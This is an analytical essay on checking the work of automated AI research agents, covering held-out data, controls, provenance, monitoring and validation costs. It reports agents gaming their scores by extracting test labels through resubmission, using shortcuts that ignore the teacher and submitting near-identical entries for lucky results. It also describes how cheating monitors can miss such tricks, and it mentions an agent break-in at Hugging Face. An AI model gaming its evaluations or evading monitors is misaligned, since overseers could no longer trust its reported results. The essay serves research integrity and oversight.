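In the earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong language model using only labels from a weaker one. The problem is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents worked mostly on chat data, where a model has to predict which of two answers people prefer.

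Their score measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels the student had closed:

score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 70% of the time closes half the gap and scores 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

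The agents had no labels, but they could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and get back a score. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made the test set a validation set, so 0.97 is probably too high, though nobody knows by how much.

Results on new tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to maths and coding, where the model has to judge whether a solution is correct. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still twice the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on coding worse.

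The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Its 0.5-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the method that scored 0.97 remains untested at production scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that they read out the production model's preferences too crudely, but they also warn that agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models at hand.

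Some entries did not solve the problem at all:

- On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, and ignored the teacher.
- On coding, agents ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked.
- Also on coding, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and which of these groups were mostly correct.
- Agents extracted test labels from the server by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and seeing whether the score rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

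Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very low, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents made their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks.

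### A protocol fixed in advance

A protocol, written before there are any results, states the claim, method, data, measure and rule for success. This stops the agent from adjusting the question to fit the results.

The follow-up study, published in August 2026, enforced part of this automatically. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 agents correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They tried to close as much of the gap as they could between the original model's score and a perfect score on three to five public benchmarks at once.

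Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, data and settings, without results. The system stored the paper under a permanent identifier, so the agent could not rewrite it later. One Claude monitor checked the code against the study's rules, and another compared the code with the paper. The scoring program rejected any code that the monitors had not approved, and any edit cancelled the approval.

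This is a good defence against papers that describe a method the code does not contain, but it does not limit how many methods an agent tries. The agents scored roughly 150 methods for each behaviour. Although each method had its own frozen paper, the best score is still inflated, as Chen and colleagues point out. The final comparison needs its own protocol.

A rule fixed in advance can also be too lenient. Chen and colleagues rejected a method for damaging general abilities only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With only 200 or 300 questions per test, a method could lower the score by about 11 points and still pass. All ten reported methods passed, and Anthropic says in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. Yet all ten models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If the training had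 no real effect on this ability, ten drops out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 times. The ten tests used the same prompts, so they were not fully independent, but a rule about the average drop would very likely have caught the problem. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues concede that their check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

The simplest way for a protocol to fail is for nothing to enforce it. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Safeguards Have to Run*, describes an agent that was supposed to recognise songs by the band Goose from live recordings and then began to study the band's improvisation. The written method required it to choose the boundaries between composed and improvised passages separately for each song, but its code treated the first and last 90 seconds of every recording as composed, a shortcut the method explicitly ruled out. Nobody had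 built a check to compare the code with the method. Meiklejohn concludes that a "natural-language instruction can describe a safeguard" but "cannot enforce one."

Scientists have long complained that fixing every analysis in advance is a burden. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues add in *The reusable holdout* that it also restricts what a researcher can investigate. The burden matters less for agents, since Chen and colleagues' agents wrote 1,601 of these short papers. The restriction still matters, because Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a prescribed workflow. So it seems best to let the agent explore freely and apply the strict protocol only to the test that will support the claim.

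### Data and scoring beyond the agent's reach

The organisers set the test data aside before the agent starts, store them where its account cannot read them, and run the scoring on a separate system. This prevents the agent from training on the test data or editing the scoring program.

Meiklejohn's agent had 25 recordings that it was supposed to leave unopened until its method was finished. A label in a data file marked them as reserved, but nothing blocked access, and the agent used 22 of them while still choosing its method.

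The training and test data also have to be split by the right unit. In an earlier attempt, the agent paired recordings to learn whether both were of the same song, then split the pairs at random. The same recording could then appear in both the training and test sets, paired with a different recording in each. No pair occurred twice, so a search for duplicate rows would have found nothing. Splitting the recordings first and then pairing them within each set avoids this leak.

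Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block their agents from the test data. The withheld benchmarks were stored under a separate user account, and only the scoring program could read them. The agents knew that a further benchmark existed for each behaviour, but not which one. For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on this further benchmark. The gains also appeared in models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

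The researchers had used the withheld benchmark to pick the best of the leading methods for tests on larger models, so it was no longer an untouched test. They therefore reserved a second test, an automated auditing tool called Petri, and did not use its results to make any choices. Petri generates new scenarios designed to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

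This is considerably stronger evidence than a high score on the benchmarks the agents were working on, but some of the withheld benchmarks were closely related to them. For power seeking, the researchers withheld other games from the same collection, and for privacy, they withheld another part of the same benchmark. A Claude model also ran and graded the Petri conversations.

In a final experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Here, however, the agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so that score could not also serve as a held-out test.

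### How held-out data wear out

Each score reveals a little about the test data, even to an agent that never sees them. Suppose an agent repeatedly submits random guesses on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Some submissions score slightly above 50% by luck and others slightly below. The agent reverses the answers in those below 50%, so that they score above it, and then answers each question by a majority vote of all its submissions.

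After the reversals, each submission gets about 51.3% right on average. Each one leans slightly towards the correct answers, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the vote is right with a probability of about

Φ(√(2*k* / π*n*)),

where Φ is the normal distribution function.

| Submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote | Accuracy on new questions |
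|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

Combining the submissions inflates the score far more than reporting the best one does. A correction for the number of attempts would be enough for the second column but is much too small for the third.

Testing a model on the same held-out data used to choose its attributes can inflate its score, even though the procedure is ordinary and looks reasonable. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label in the training data also appeared in the held-out data, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. On the same held-out data, the classifier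 scored over 63%, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

The size of the error follows from the selection rule. The analyst kept only attributes whose correlation on the held-out data was more than one standard deviation from zero. By chance alone, such correlations average 1.53 standard deviations, and adding up 500 of them gives an accuracy of

Φ(1.53 × √(500 / 10,000)) = Φ(0.34) ≈ 63%.

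The safest remedy is a new held-out set for every round, which is expensive. Dwork and colleagues proposed a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the held-out data:

1. The analyst submits a candidate, and the program computes its score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds some random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
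3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

With a threshold of 4 percentage points, this prevented the false 63% result in the coin-flip experiment. When the researchers made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The analyst can make a great many successful checks because they reveal almost nothing about the held-out data, and only failures use it up. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015), a plain-language account by one of the inventors, reports that the number of failures a held-out set allows grows roughly with the square of its size. Ten times as much data allows about a hundred times as many failures.

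Thresholdout's mathematical guarantee requires far more data than most projects have. For 100 questions, ten failures and answers within 5 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence, the formula in the 2015 paper requires more than 50 million held-out examples. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and say the theoretical values aren't meant to be used directly. With ordinary amounts of data, Thresholdout still slows the loss of reliability that comes from reusing held-out data, but without a usable guarantee.

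The method might have helped in the April study. Those agents had no labels and therefore no training score to compare, but the method works with any advance estimate. An agent could have estimated its own score and received the real one only if the estimate was clearly wrong. Changing the prediction for one example to extract its label would then have revealed nothing. But an agent looking for gains of one point would have received no useful feedback if the threshold were four. For leaderboards, Hardt recommends a variant called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a clear margin.

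None of this makes data usable as a holdout once the agent has already used it. In *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, Meiklejohn calls held-out data "a promise about unavailable information", and moving the files to a new folder does not make their information unavailable again.

### Confirmation with new random seeds

An agent that reports the best of many runs overstates how well its method works, and telling it not to do this is often useless. In one run described in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an agent decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries in a row. A reader of the post had told Claude that only a hidden final test counted, but the last 13 of Claude's 20 submissions were still the same algorithm with different seeds.

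A confirmatory run removes the benefit. Once the agent has frozen its method, the organisers draw new seeds, run the method and the baseline equally often and report the average of all the runs. If *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* is the gain they want to detect, an 80% chance of detecting it takes about

16 × (*s* / *d*)²

runs of each. A gain as large as the standard deviation needs 16 runs of the method and 16 of the baseline, while a gain twice as large needs only four of each.

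A rerun with new seeds has to start from the first step of the experiment. In an extreme case in the April study, an agent trained models with many seeds, picked the best model, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Rerunning only the last step with new seeds would keep all the earlier lucky choices. The organisers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a failed run, or the agent can discard a poor result as a crash. New seeds don't address luck with the test questions.

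The follow-up study's comparison with people illustrates the difference. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers and trained models on each idea with three seeds. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas for all seven behaviours the humans worked on, but the agents' figure was the top score from roughly 150 methods. If all 150 had been equally good, noise alone would have put the best about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The human researchers also could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

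### Controls with known answers

A control is a case where the organisers know what result a sound experiment should give. If the result is different, there is a fault in the data, the code or the scoring.

The message classifier with the leaked duplicates would have failed a simple control. Suppose the company replaces each staff label with "urgent" or "not urgent" at random, with equal probability. It computes the random label from the text, so identical messages get the same one. A classifier can't predict these labels for messages it hasn't seen, so its accuracy on a sound test would be about 50%. Trained on these labels, the company's classifier would still get the 1,200 leaked messages right, along with about half of the other 800, for a total of about 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%.

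How the company shuffles the labels matters, though. If it shuffled them row by row, copies of a message would get unrelated labels, and memorising them would no longer help. The control would then give a falsely reassuring 50%, because a control can only reveal faults that are still present after it is constructed.

Controls could also have exposed some of the shortcuts in the April study. The organisers could have replaced the weak teacher's labels with coin flips. A method that still scored well would not be learning from the teacher, but it might legitimately be drawing on abilities the strong model already had. A second control could therefore have replaced the strong model with one that cannot do the task. An agent that always picks the most common answer to a maths problem would get the same score under both controls, which would reveal the shortcut.

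A positive control contains a real effect that the experiment should find, like the 20 informative attributes in Dwork and colleagues' simulation. Without one, an agent may report that a promising idea does not work when the real problem is a bug in the agent's experiment code.

### What the cheating monitor leaves unchecked

Chen and colleagues found the 39 cheating attempts by having Claude models search all 1,601 transcripts after the runs. Claude Sonnet 5 read each transcript in pieces and rated how suspicious each piece was from 1 to 5. A single rating of 4 was enough to flag the transcript, and Claude Opus 4.8 then read it in full to confirm.

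In most of the 39 attempts, the agent resubmitted in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but in ten it created training data that imitated a benchmark's format. Only one attempt reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported method.

The agents, the monitors that approved their code and the model that confirmed the flags were all Claude Opus 4.8, and the screening model was another Claude model. If Claude models tend to regard some shortcut as legitimate, all of them may let it through. *ReproBridge* gives some reason to worry about this, since its Claude auditor rejected far fewer of the Claude models' results than an OpenAI-based auditor did. The confirmation step cannot catch shortcuts that the screening missed, because it only examines flagged transcripts.

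The monitor also depends on agents writing down what they are doing. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade detection. An easy way to test this dependence would be to delete the written reasoning from the 39 transcripts, leave the commands and outputs, and count how many the monitor still flags. Researchers would have to plant examples of cheating to learn about the kinds the monitor has never caught.

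### Planted cases

Physicists did this in September 2010 at LIGO, a pair of American observatories built to detect gravitational waves, which had not yet found any. A small team secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate the signal of two dense objects spiralling into each other. The other scientists had agreed that this might happen but did not know when.

The sociologist Harry Collins followed a project to detect gravitational waves, and in *Gravity's Ghost and Big Dog* (2013) he describes how its scientists were tested with a planted signal. The analysis software picked up the signal within minutes. The scientists studied it for six months, estimated that noise would produce something similar less than once in 7,000 years, and wrote a paper announcing the discovery. They learned that the signal was fake when they opened a sealed envelope in March 2011. In an earlier test, in 2007,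 they had noticed a planted signal but had not been confident enough to claim a discovery.

A blind injection tests the people as well as the software, including whether they will commit to a conclusion. But one or two injections are too few to measure what share of signals the scientists would catch. LIGO's analysts measure that by openly adding large numbers of simulated signals to copies of the data.

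Forensic laboratories can plant cases more often. Analysts know when they are taking an ordinary proficiency test and may take more care than usual. At the Houston Forensic Science Center, quality staff prepare evidence with known answers and submit it as if it came from a real case. Hundl and colleagues, who work there, reported in 2020 that the laboratory completed 901 such samples between 2015 and 2018, and that analysts recognised only 51 of them (6%) as tests.

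To test the people or programs that check research agents' work, an organisation could start with results that experts have already checked and judged sound. Someone copies each result and introduces one realistic fault, such as a smaller dataset or unreported runs. They change the logs and text to match, because a careless edit would be easier to find than the fault itself. They then mix the copies into the normal workload and keep a sealed list of them.

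Some copies should contain only harmless edits. If the checkers object to these too, they are reacting to signs of editing. After the test, the organisation can ask the checkers which results they thought were planted, to find out whether the planted results were convincing. It must also remove every planted result before anyone publishes or relies on it.

The resulting estimate of sensitivity is rough unless there are many planted faults. If the checkers catch 14 out of 20, their sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% interval from 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%. This uncertainty matters because ruling out a fault rate of 1% takes 427 readings with no faults found if sensitivity is 70%, but about 620 if it is 48%.

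### Provenance records

A provenance record links each claim in a report to the data, code and run it came from. For a score, it might contain the run ID, the exact version of the code, the random seed and a hash of the data file. The system that runs the experiments should write the record automatically, in a place the agent cannot edit. A checker can then find the source of a number in minutes, and an agent cannot easily attach a score to the wrong program.

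Without such records, data from abandoned experiments can end up in later ones, as happened to Meiklejohn. After abandoning two series of experiments because of their faults, Meiklejohn had the agent delete everything from the project folder. But 1,120 measurement files remained in shared storage, and a later series used 131 of them to set one of its thresholds. Removing them changed the threshold only slightly, but nobody could have known that in advance because there was no record of where all the files had come from.

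Few developers of research agents publish enough for an outsider to trace a result. In the August 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues, 20 of the 24 systems (83%) came with code, but only nine (38%) came with seeds or traces. Developers also described a method of checking whether the agent's ideas were new for only 38% of the systems. This novelty figure is less reliable because the survey's two raters agreed less well on novelty than on released materials.

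Some agents are now designed to keep detailed provenance records. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a system built for this purpose. XCIENTIST stores the passages from earlier papers that motivate each idea. Before an experiment, it writes a contract that specifies the baseline, the permitted changes and the files the experiment must produce. Separate validators inspect these files before the project can move on, and failed checks stay in the record.

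The developers compared XCIENTIST with three other agents on three research tasks. They checked whether each claim about earlier work matched its source, whether the code that ran implemented the method described, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. The totals here add up their counts for all three tasks.

| Agent | Checks | Confirmed mismatches | Impossible to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
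| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (1%) | 26 (7%) |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (6%) | 51 (42%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (1%) | 56 (50%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5%) | 65 (59%) |

Most of XCIENTIST's advantage is in the last column. Its records let the auditors settle far more claims, but confirmed mismatches were too rare across all the agents to show that XCIENTIST's claims are more often true. Its developers also conducted the audit, using categories they had designed the system around.

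An experiment can be faulty even when its record is complete. ScientistOne also links its claims to evidence, but one of its papers reported a score that came from scrambling a table. A good record does make it easier to see which claims the evidence supports. In one of the three tasks, XCIENTIST designed a memory for language-model agents that answered questions better than an existing system while using 64% less text per question. Wang and colleagues could trace that result to the runs that produced it, and they could also see from the records that some components had not been tested separately. They therefore credit the gain to the system as a whole.

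## What validation costs and when it pays

Reserved test data, planted faults and provenance records all take time and money that a laboratory could spend on more experiments. Few results justify all of them. Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely the result is to be wrong and how serious an unnoticed error would be.

### A break-even rule

Let *p* be the probability that a result is wrong, *s* the checker's sensitivity and *H* the loss that the laboratory avoids by learning of the error now. The check finds an error with probability *ps*, so it saves *psH* on average. It costs *c* to carry out, and it sometimes raises a false alarm. If the checker objects to a share *f* of sound results and each false alarm costs *A* to resolve, the check pays when

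*psH* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fA*.

Suppose one result in five is wrong, the checker catches 70% of errors, and each check costs $1,000. Ignoring false alarms, checking breaks even if an uncaught error would cause a loss of $1,000 / (0.2 × 0.7), or about $7,100. If the checker also objects to 10% of sound results, and each false alarm costs $2,000 to resolve, false alarms add an average of $160 per check and raise the break-even loss to about $8,300.

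*H* includes only losses that the check prevents, so it is easy to overestimate. Suppose an agent reports that a new training trick looks promising, and the laboratory plans one follow-up experiment for $2,000. Errors are common at this exploratory stage, so let *p* be 0.4. The check would save 0.4 × 0.7 × $2,000 = $560 on average, which is less than the check costs. The laboratory should run the follow-up without the check, preferably with new seeds and new data, since the follow-up will test the trick anyway.

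If ten later projects, each costing $5,000, will rely on the trick, an error could waste $50,000. Even if *p* has fallen to 0.2, the check saves $7,000 on average, and it would still pay if only 3% of such results were wrong. So the best time to check a result is often just before other work starts to depend on it. When *p* is known to be very low, checking less can be sensible, as it was for many clinical trials and for high-quality gene variants.

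Waiting for a check also has a cost. Suppose the check takes two weeks and the laboratory would spend the $50,000 for the ten projects evenly over ten weeks. If it starts them at once, it will have spent $10,000 by the time the checker reports, with a 14% chance that the checker finds an error and the money is wasted. Starting at once therefore wastes $1,400 on average, so the laboratory should wait only if a two-week delay costs less than that.

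A second check is worth less than the first. If a checker that catches 70% of errors finds nothing, the probability of an error falls from 20% to about 7%, and the break-even loss for another $1,000 check rises to about $20,500. The break-even loss is even higher if the second checker tends to miss the same errors as the first.

### What checks have cost

Checks by people are expensive mainly because they take many hours. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) cites a project whose human teams spent an average of 13 active days reproducing an article and testing its robustness, even with the original data and code. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) reports that a team took about 45 hours to rebuild the analysis of one 1996 sociology paper, and that an AI system did about as well. At an assumed $100 per hour, 45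 hours cost $4,500. With the same *p* and *s* as before, such a check pays for itself only if the potential loss is at least about $32,000.

AI checks cost far less. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents tested how ten management papers held up under other reasonable analyses. This cost $28 to $96 per paper and took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time. These were easy cases because each paper's main estimate could already be reproduced from its published files. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports that AI cut the researchers' effort to between a quarter and a sixth of what it would have been, for about $34 in model calls. But the researchers estimated from memory how long the work would have taken without AI, so the reduction is only a rough estimate.

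FactReview is an AI reviewer that can also run a paper's code. Yue and colleagues spent an average of $3.20 per paper on model calls, including $1.17 for checking the literature. For papers where at least one experiment ran to completion, the total cost was $14.40, of which $10.30 was for computing.

Of the 28 papers with code, 14 had an experiment that ran to completion, but only eight yielded evidence that matched the conditions of a claim. The 14 papers cost about $200 in total, so each of the eight useful ones cost at least $25. Reviewers' time still costs more. They took 95.6 minutes per paper on their own and 24.8 minutes with FactReview. At $100 per hour, 24.8 minutes costs $41, nearly three times as much as the review itself.

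More computing time does not guarantee a successful check. *RECLAIM* (2026) gave AI agents 8, 32 or 96 hours on a high-end graphics processor to reproduce a machine-learning paper. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded for 14 of 34 papers when it had to run existing code, 9 of 33 when it had to retrain models and 4 of 33 when it had to reimplement the method. It used only 26% of the time available, so the main obstacle was probably its own ability, and stronger models would probably do better.

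Preparing for a check is usually much cheaper than reconstructing an experiment later. Gao and Xiao's agents reproduced the main estimates of 15 of 18 papers (83%) when they found the authors' data or code, and 113 of 287 (39%) when they did not. Authors who share their files may also be more careful, so the files may not explain the whole difference. Suppose saving everything a checker would need costs $200 and reconstructing it later costs $3,000. Saving it pays if the chance that somebody will want to check the result is more than 1 in 15. Running Anthropic's nine agents on one research problem cost about $18,000, so a $1,000 check would have added less than 6%.

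### An audit before publication

A conference can make this preparation a condition of publication. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how STAI-X 2026 audited the code of its 36 accepted papers. For each table and figure, the paper's authors stated which command produces it, how long the command takes to run and which parts nobody else can reproduce. An AI agent then had 30 minutes per result to inspect and run the code. A second agent decided whether the authors needed to explain or fix anything, and people approved each request before the authors received it.

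The agent got fresh output for only 48 of the 133 results. Most of the 85 failures did not lead to a request, because a long run time or private data is not a fault if the authors have disclosed it. Three results whose code ran also needed attention because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper. The organisers sent authors 20 requests about ten papers. Fourteen requests concerned missing code, nine of them about a single paper.

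All ten teams updated their code, and reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests. But in six cases, the agent could not fully reproduce the result and recommended closing the request after confirming that the missing code had been added.

When Dong and colleagues later repeated the first audit on the ten papers, it took a median of 40 minutes and an average of 25 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per paper. They did not report how many hours authors and human reviewers spent, and that time may well have cost more.

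Keeping the cost low made the validation less thorough. For 68 of the 133 results, the agent lacked the time or resources for a full reproduction. Its judgments also varied. In three repeat audits of the same 39 results, it recommended action on 22, 25 and 21. People corrected some of its mistakes. For example, the agent reported that a calculation was missing, but a reviewer found it elsewhere in the code.

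The authors' instructions saved work but also steered the agent. When Dong and colleagues replaced the completed checklists with blank ones, the share of judgments that called for action rose from 58% to 72%, partly because the agent no longer knew which limits the authors had disclosed. However, the instructions for one table told the agent to assemble it from saved results, and all three agents with the checklist did so. One agent without the checklist looked at the code that had generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper. A checker should therefore use the authors' instructions to get the code running, then spend some time on parts the instructions do not mention.

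### How much machines should check

In a 2026 newsletter, the climate policy researcher Roger Pielke argues that checking research now takes far less work than it used to. A well-written paper describes its data, methods and equations, so an AI system can turn it into code and compare the results with the published ones. Scientists get little credit for checking one another's work, and most published work has never been closely checked, so even an imperfect AI check is an improvement. Pielke used Claude Code to repeat his own 1999 paper on El Niño and hurricane damage, confirmed its findings and extended them to 28 later hurricane seasons. He still wants experts to supervise the work and judge how much a discrepancy matters.

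At this price, Gao and Xiao could use agents to reanalyse 324 finance papers based on a total of 13 natural experiments, events such as a new state law that affect some companies and not others. For each paper, the agents rebuilt the data if necessary, tried to reproduce the main estimate, and then repeated the analysis with other defensible choices, typically in 192 combinations. This took a median of 22 hours and 126 million tokens per paper. At 13 working days per paper, human teams would have needed more than 4,000 working days.

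The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates that showed an effect in a particular direction. On average, only 25% of the alternative analyses gave an effect in the published direction with a p-value below 0.10. In 50 of 306 papers, a single choice decided whether the finding held up. A small sample of papers would have given much worse estimates of these patterns.

But the 42% figure does not measure how many of these papers are right. The agents had the authors' data or code for only 20 papers, and in most of the failed reproductions their number of observations differed from the authors'. Gao and Xiao also stress that a credible study does not have to survive every defensible analysis. When other agents checked the code for the alternative analyses, they found serious or critical errors in many of the first versions, and serious errors remained in the code for 69 papers at the end.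 All of these agents were Claude models, so they may have overlooked the same problems.

False alarms are a problem for automated replication. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), most of the mismatches the researchers inspected in one group came from differences in units, for example when a paper reported dollars and the dataset used cents. According to Dong and colleagues, organisers of a large project to reproduce ICML papers withdrew an accusation of error after discovering that they had compared run times in different units. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that a replication agent called Faraday failed to replicate several results that its developers believe to be sound.

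Tools that make it easier to check research also make it easier to accuse researchers of errors. Pielke describes an anonymous AI audit of 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of inequality feature in arguments for a wealth tax. The auditors listed 147 serious problems, though they classed 94 as contested choices and said that none overturned a core result outright. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job". The auditors published neither code nor data, which makes their findings hard to check. If each problem took two hours to answer, Saez and Zucman would need about 300 hours. The auditors do not spend that time themselves, but anyone judging whether such audits are worthwhile has to include it in *A*.

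*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* also starts from the abundance of AI-generated results and concludes that the scarce resource is the attention needed to decide which ones to trust. It cites a study in which AI reviewers of student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. If that is typical, every machine report creates work for an expert, and experts should spend their time on a well-chosen sample.

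In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating a break-in by its agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

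*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) estimates that the gap between what agents produce and what people can verify could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. This estimate deserves little weight because it extrapolates the length of tasks that agents can complete rather than the number of results they produce. It also assumes that people never get faster at checking, although FactReview's reviewers became almost four times as fast.

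The reason to have another team fully replicate a result is that some errors leave no sign in the records. Large projects have reproduced only 36% of tested results in psychology and 61% in experimental economics, and nobody could have told from the original files which ones would fail. A code audit or a spot check costs less but catches almost none of these errors. If *p* is 0.2, a replication that costs $60,000 and catches 90% of errors breaks even when an undetected error would cause a loss of about $333,000. Replication is therefore too expensive for most of what agents produce, but not for a result that will determine a drug trial or a safety decision.

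Whether machines or experts should do most of the checking depends largely on how often machines catch the most harmful errors and whether anyone can tell beforehand which results matter most. In an invented example, a laboratory has 1,000 results. Of these, 180 contain a wrong number, and each of those errors costs $2,000. Another 20 have a conclusion that does not follow, and each of those costs $100,000. All 20 are among the 100 results that other projects use most. A machine catches 70% of the wrong numbers but only 5% of the wrong conclusions, while experts catch 70% of both. Checking all the results by machine and resolving the false alarms costs about $35,000, the same as 35 expert checks.

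| How the laboratory spends $35,000 | Wrong numbers caught | Wrong conclusions caught | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine checks all 1,000 results | 126 | 1 | $352,000 |
| Experts check 35 of the 100 most used results | 4.4 | 4.9 | $499,000 |
| Experts check 35 results at random | 4.4 | 0.5 | $58,000 |

The experts do better than the machine only if they know which results matter and the machine catches no more than about 12% of the wrong conclusions. FactReview may already be well above that, since it caught 82% of the faulty or doubtful claims behind papers' main contributions. However, that figure covers only claims that human annotators had identified, not errors they missed.

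In this example the laboratory should do both checks, because they catch mostly different errors and each prevents losses of at least ten times its cost. Combining checks would also be a sensible default for real laboratories, with machines checking everything, experts reading the results that other work depends on plus a small random sample, and another team replicating the few results whose failure would be very expensive.

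### Who pays and who controls access

The people who would benefit from a check are often not the ones who would have to pay for it. Suppose the ten $5,000 projects from the earlier example belong to ten different laboratories. The $1,000 check would save them $7,000 in total but only $700 each, so none of them has a reason to pay for it alone. The laboratory that produced the result may have even less reason, because it would be embarrassed if the check found an error. A funder, journal, conference or other body that acts for all of them has to pay for the check or require it.

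Leading AI companies have started to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, but the evaluators' work depends heavily on the terms set by whoever controls access. In early October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

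On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. SecureBio, which is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report, is at the lowest level, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the second level can publish without approval. METR, at the third, has similar publication rights and much wider access.

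In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's terms are the most detailed of those made public. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
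| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrowly defined ones | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | It can publicly question them without revealing the content | It can explain how they affect its conclusions |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Two reports, but anything known only from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation |

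Apollo can report when OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. This right lets readers distinguish a result where the evaluators found no problems from one where they were not allowed to look.

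According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages. These rules restrict access to one of the best sources an outside checker can have, because employees know about failed runs and discarded data that no report mentions. Critics note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

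Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is hard to call an outside check, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

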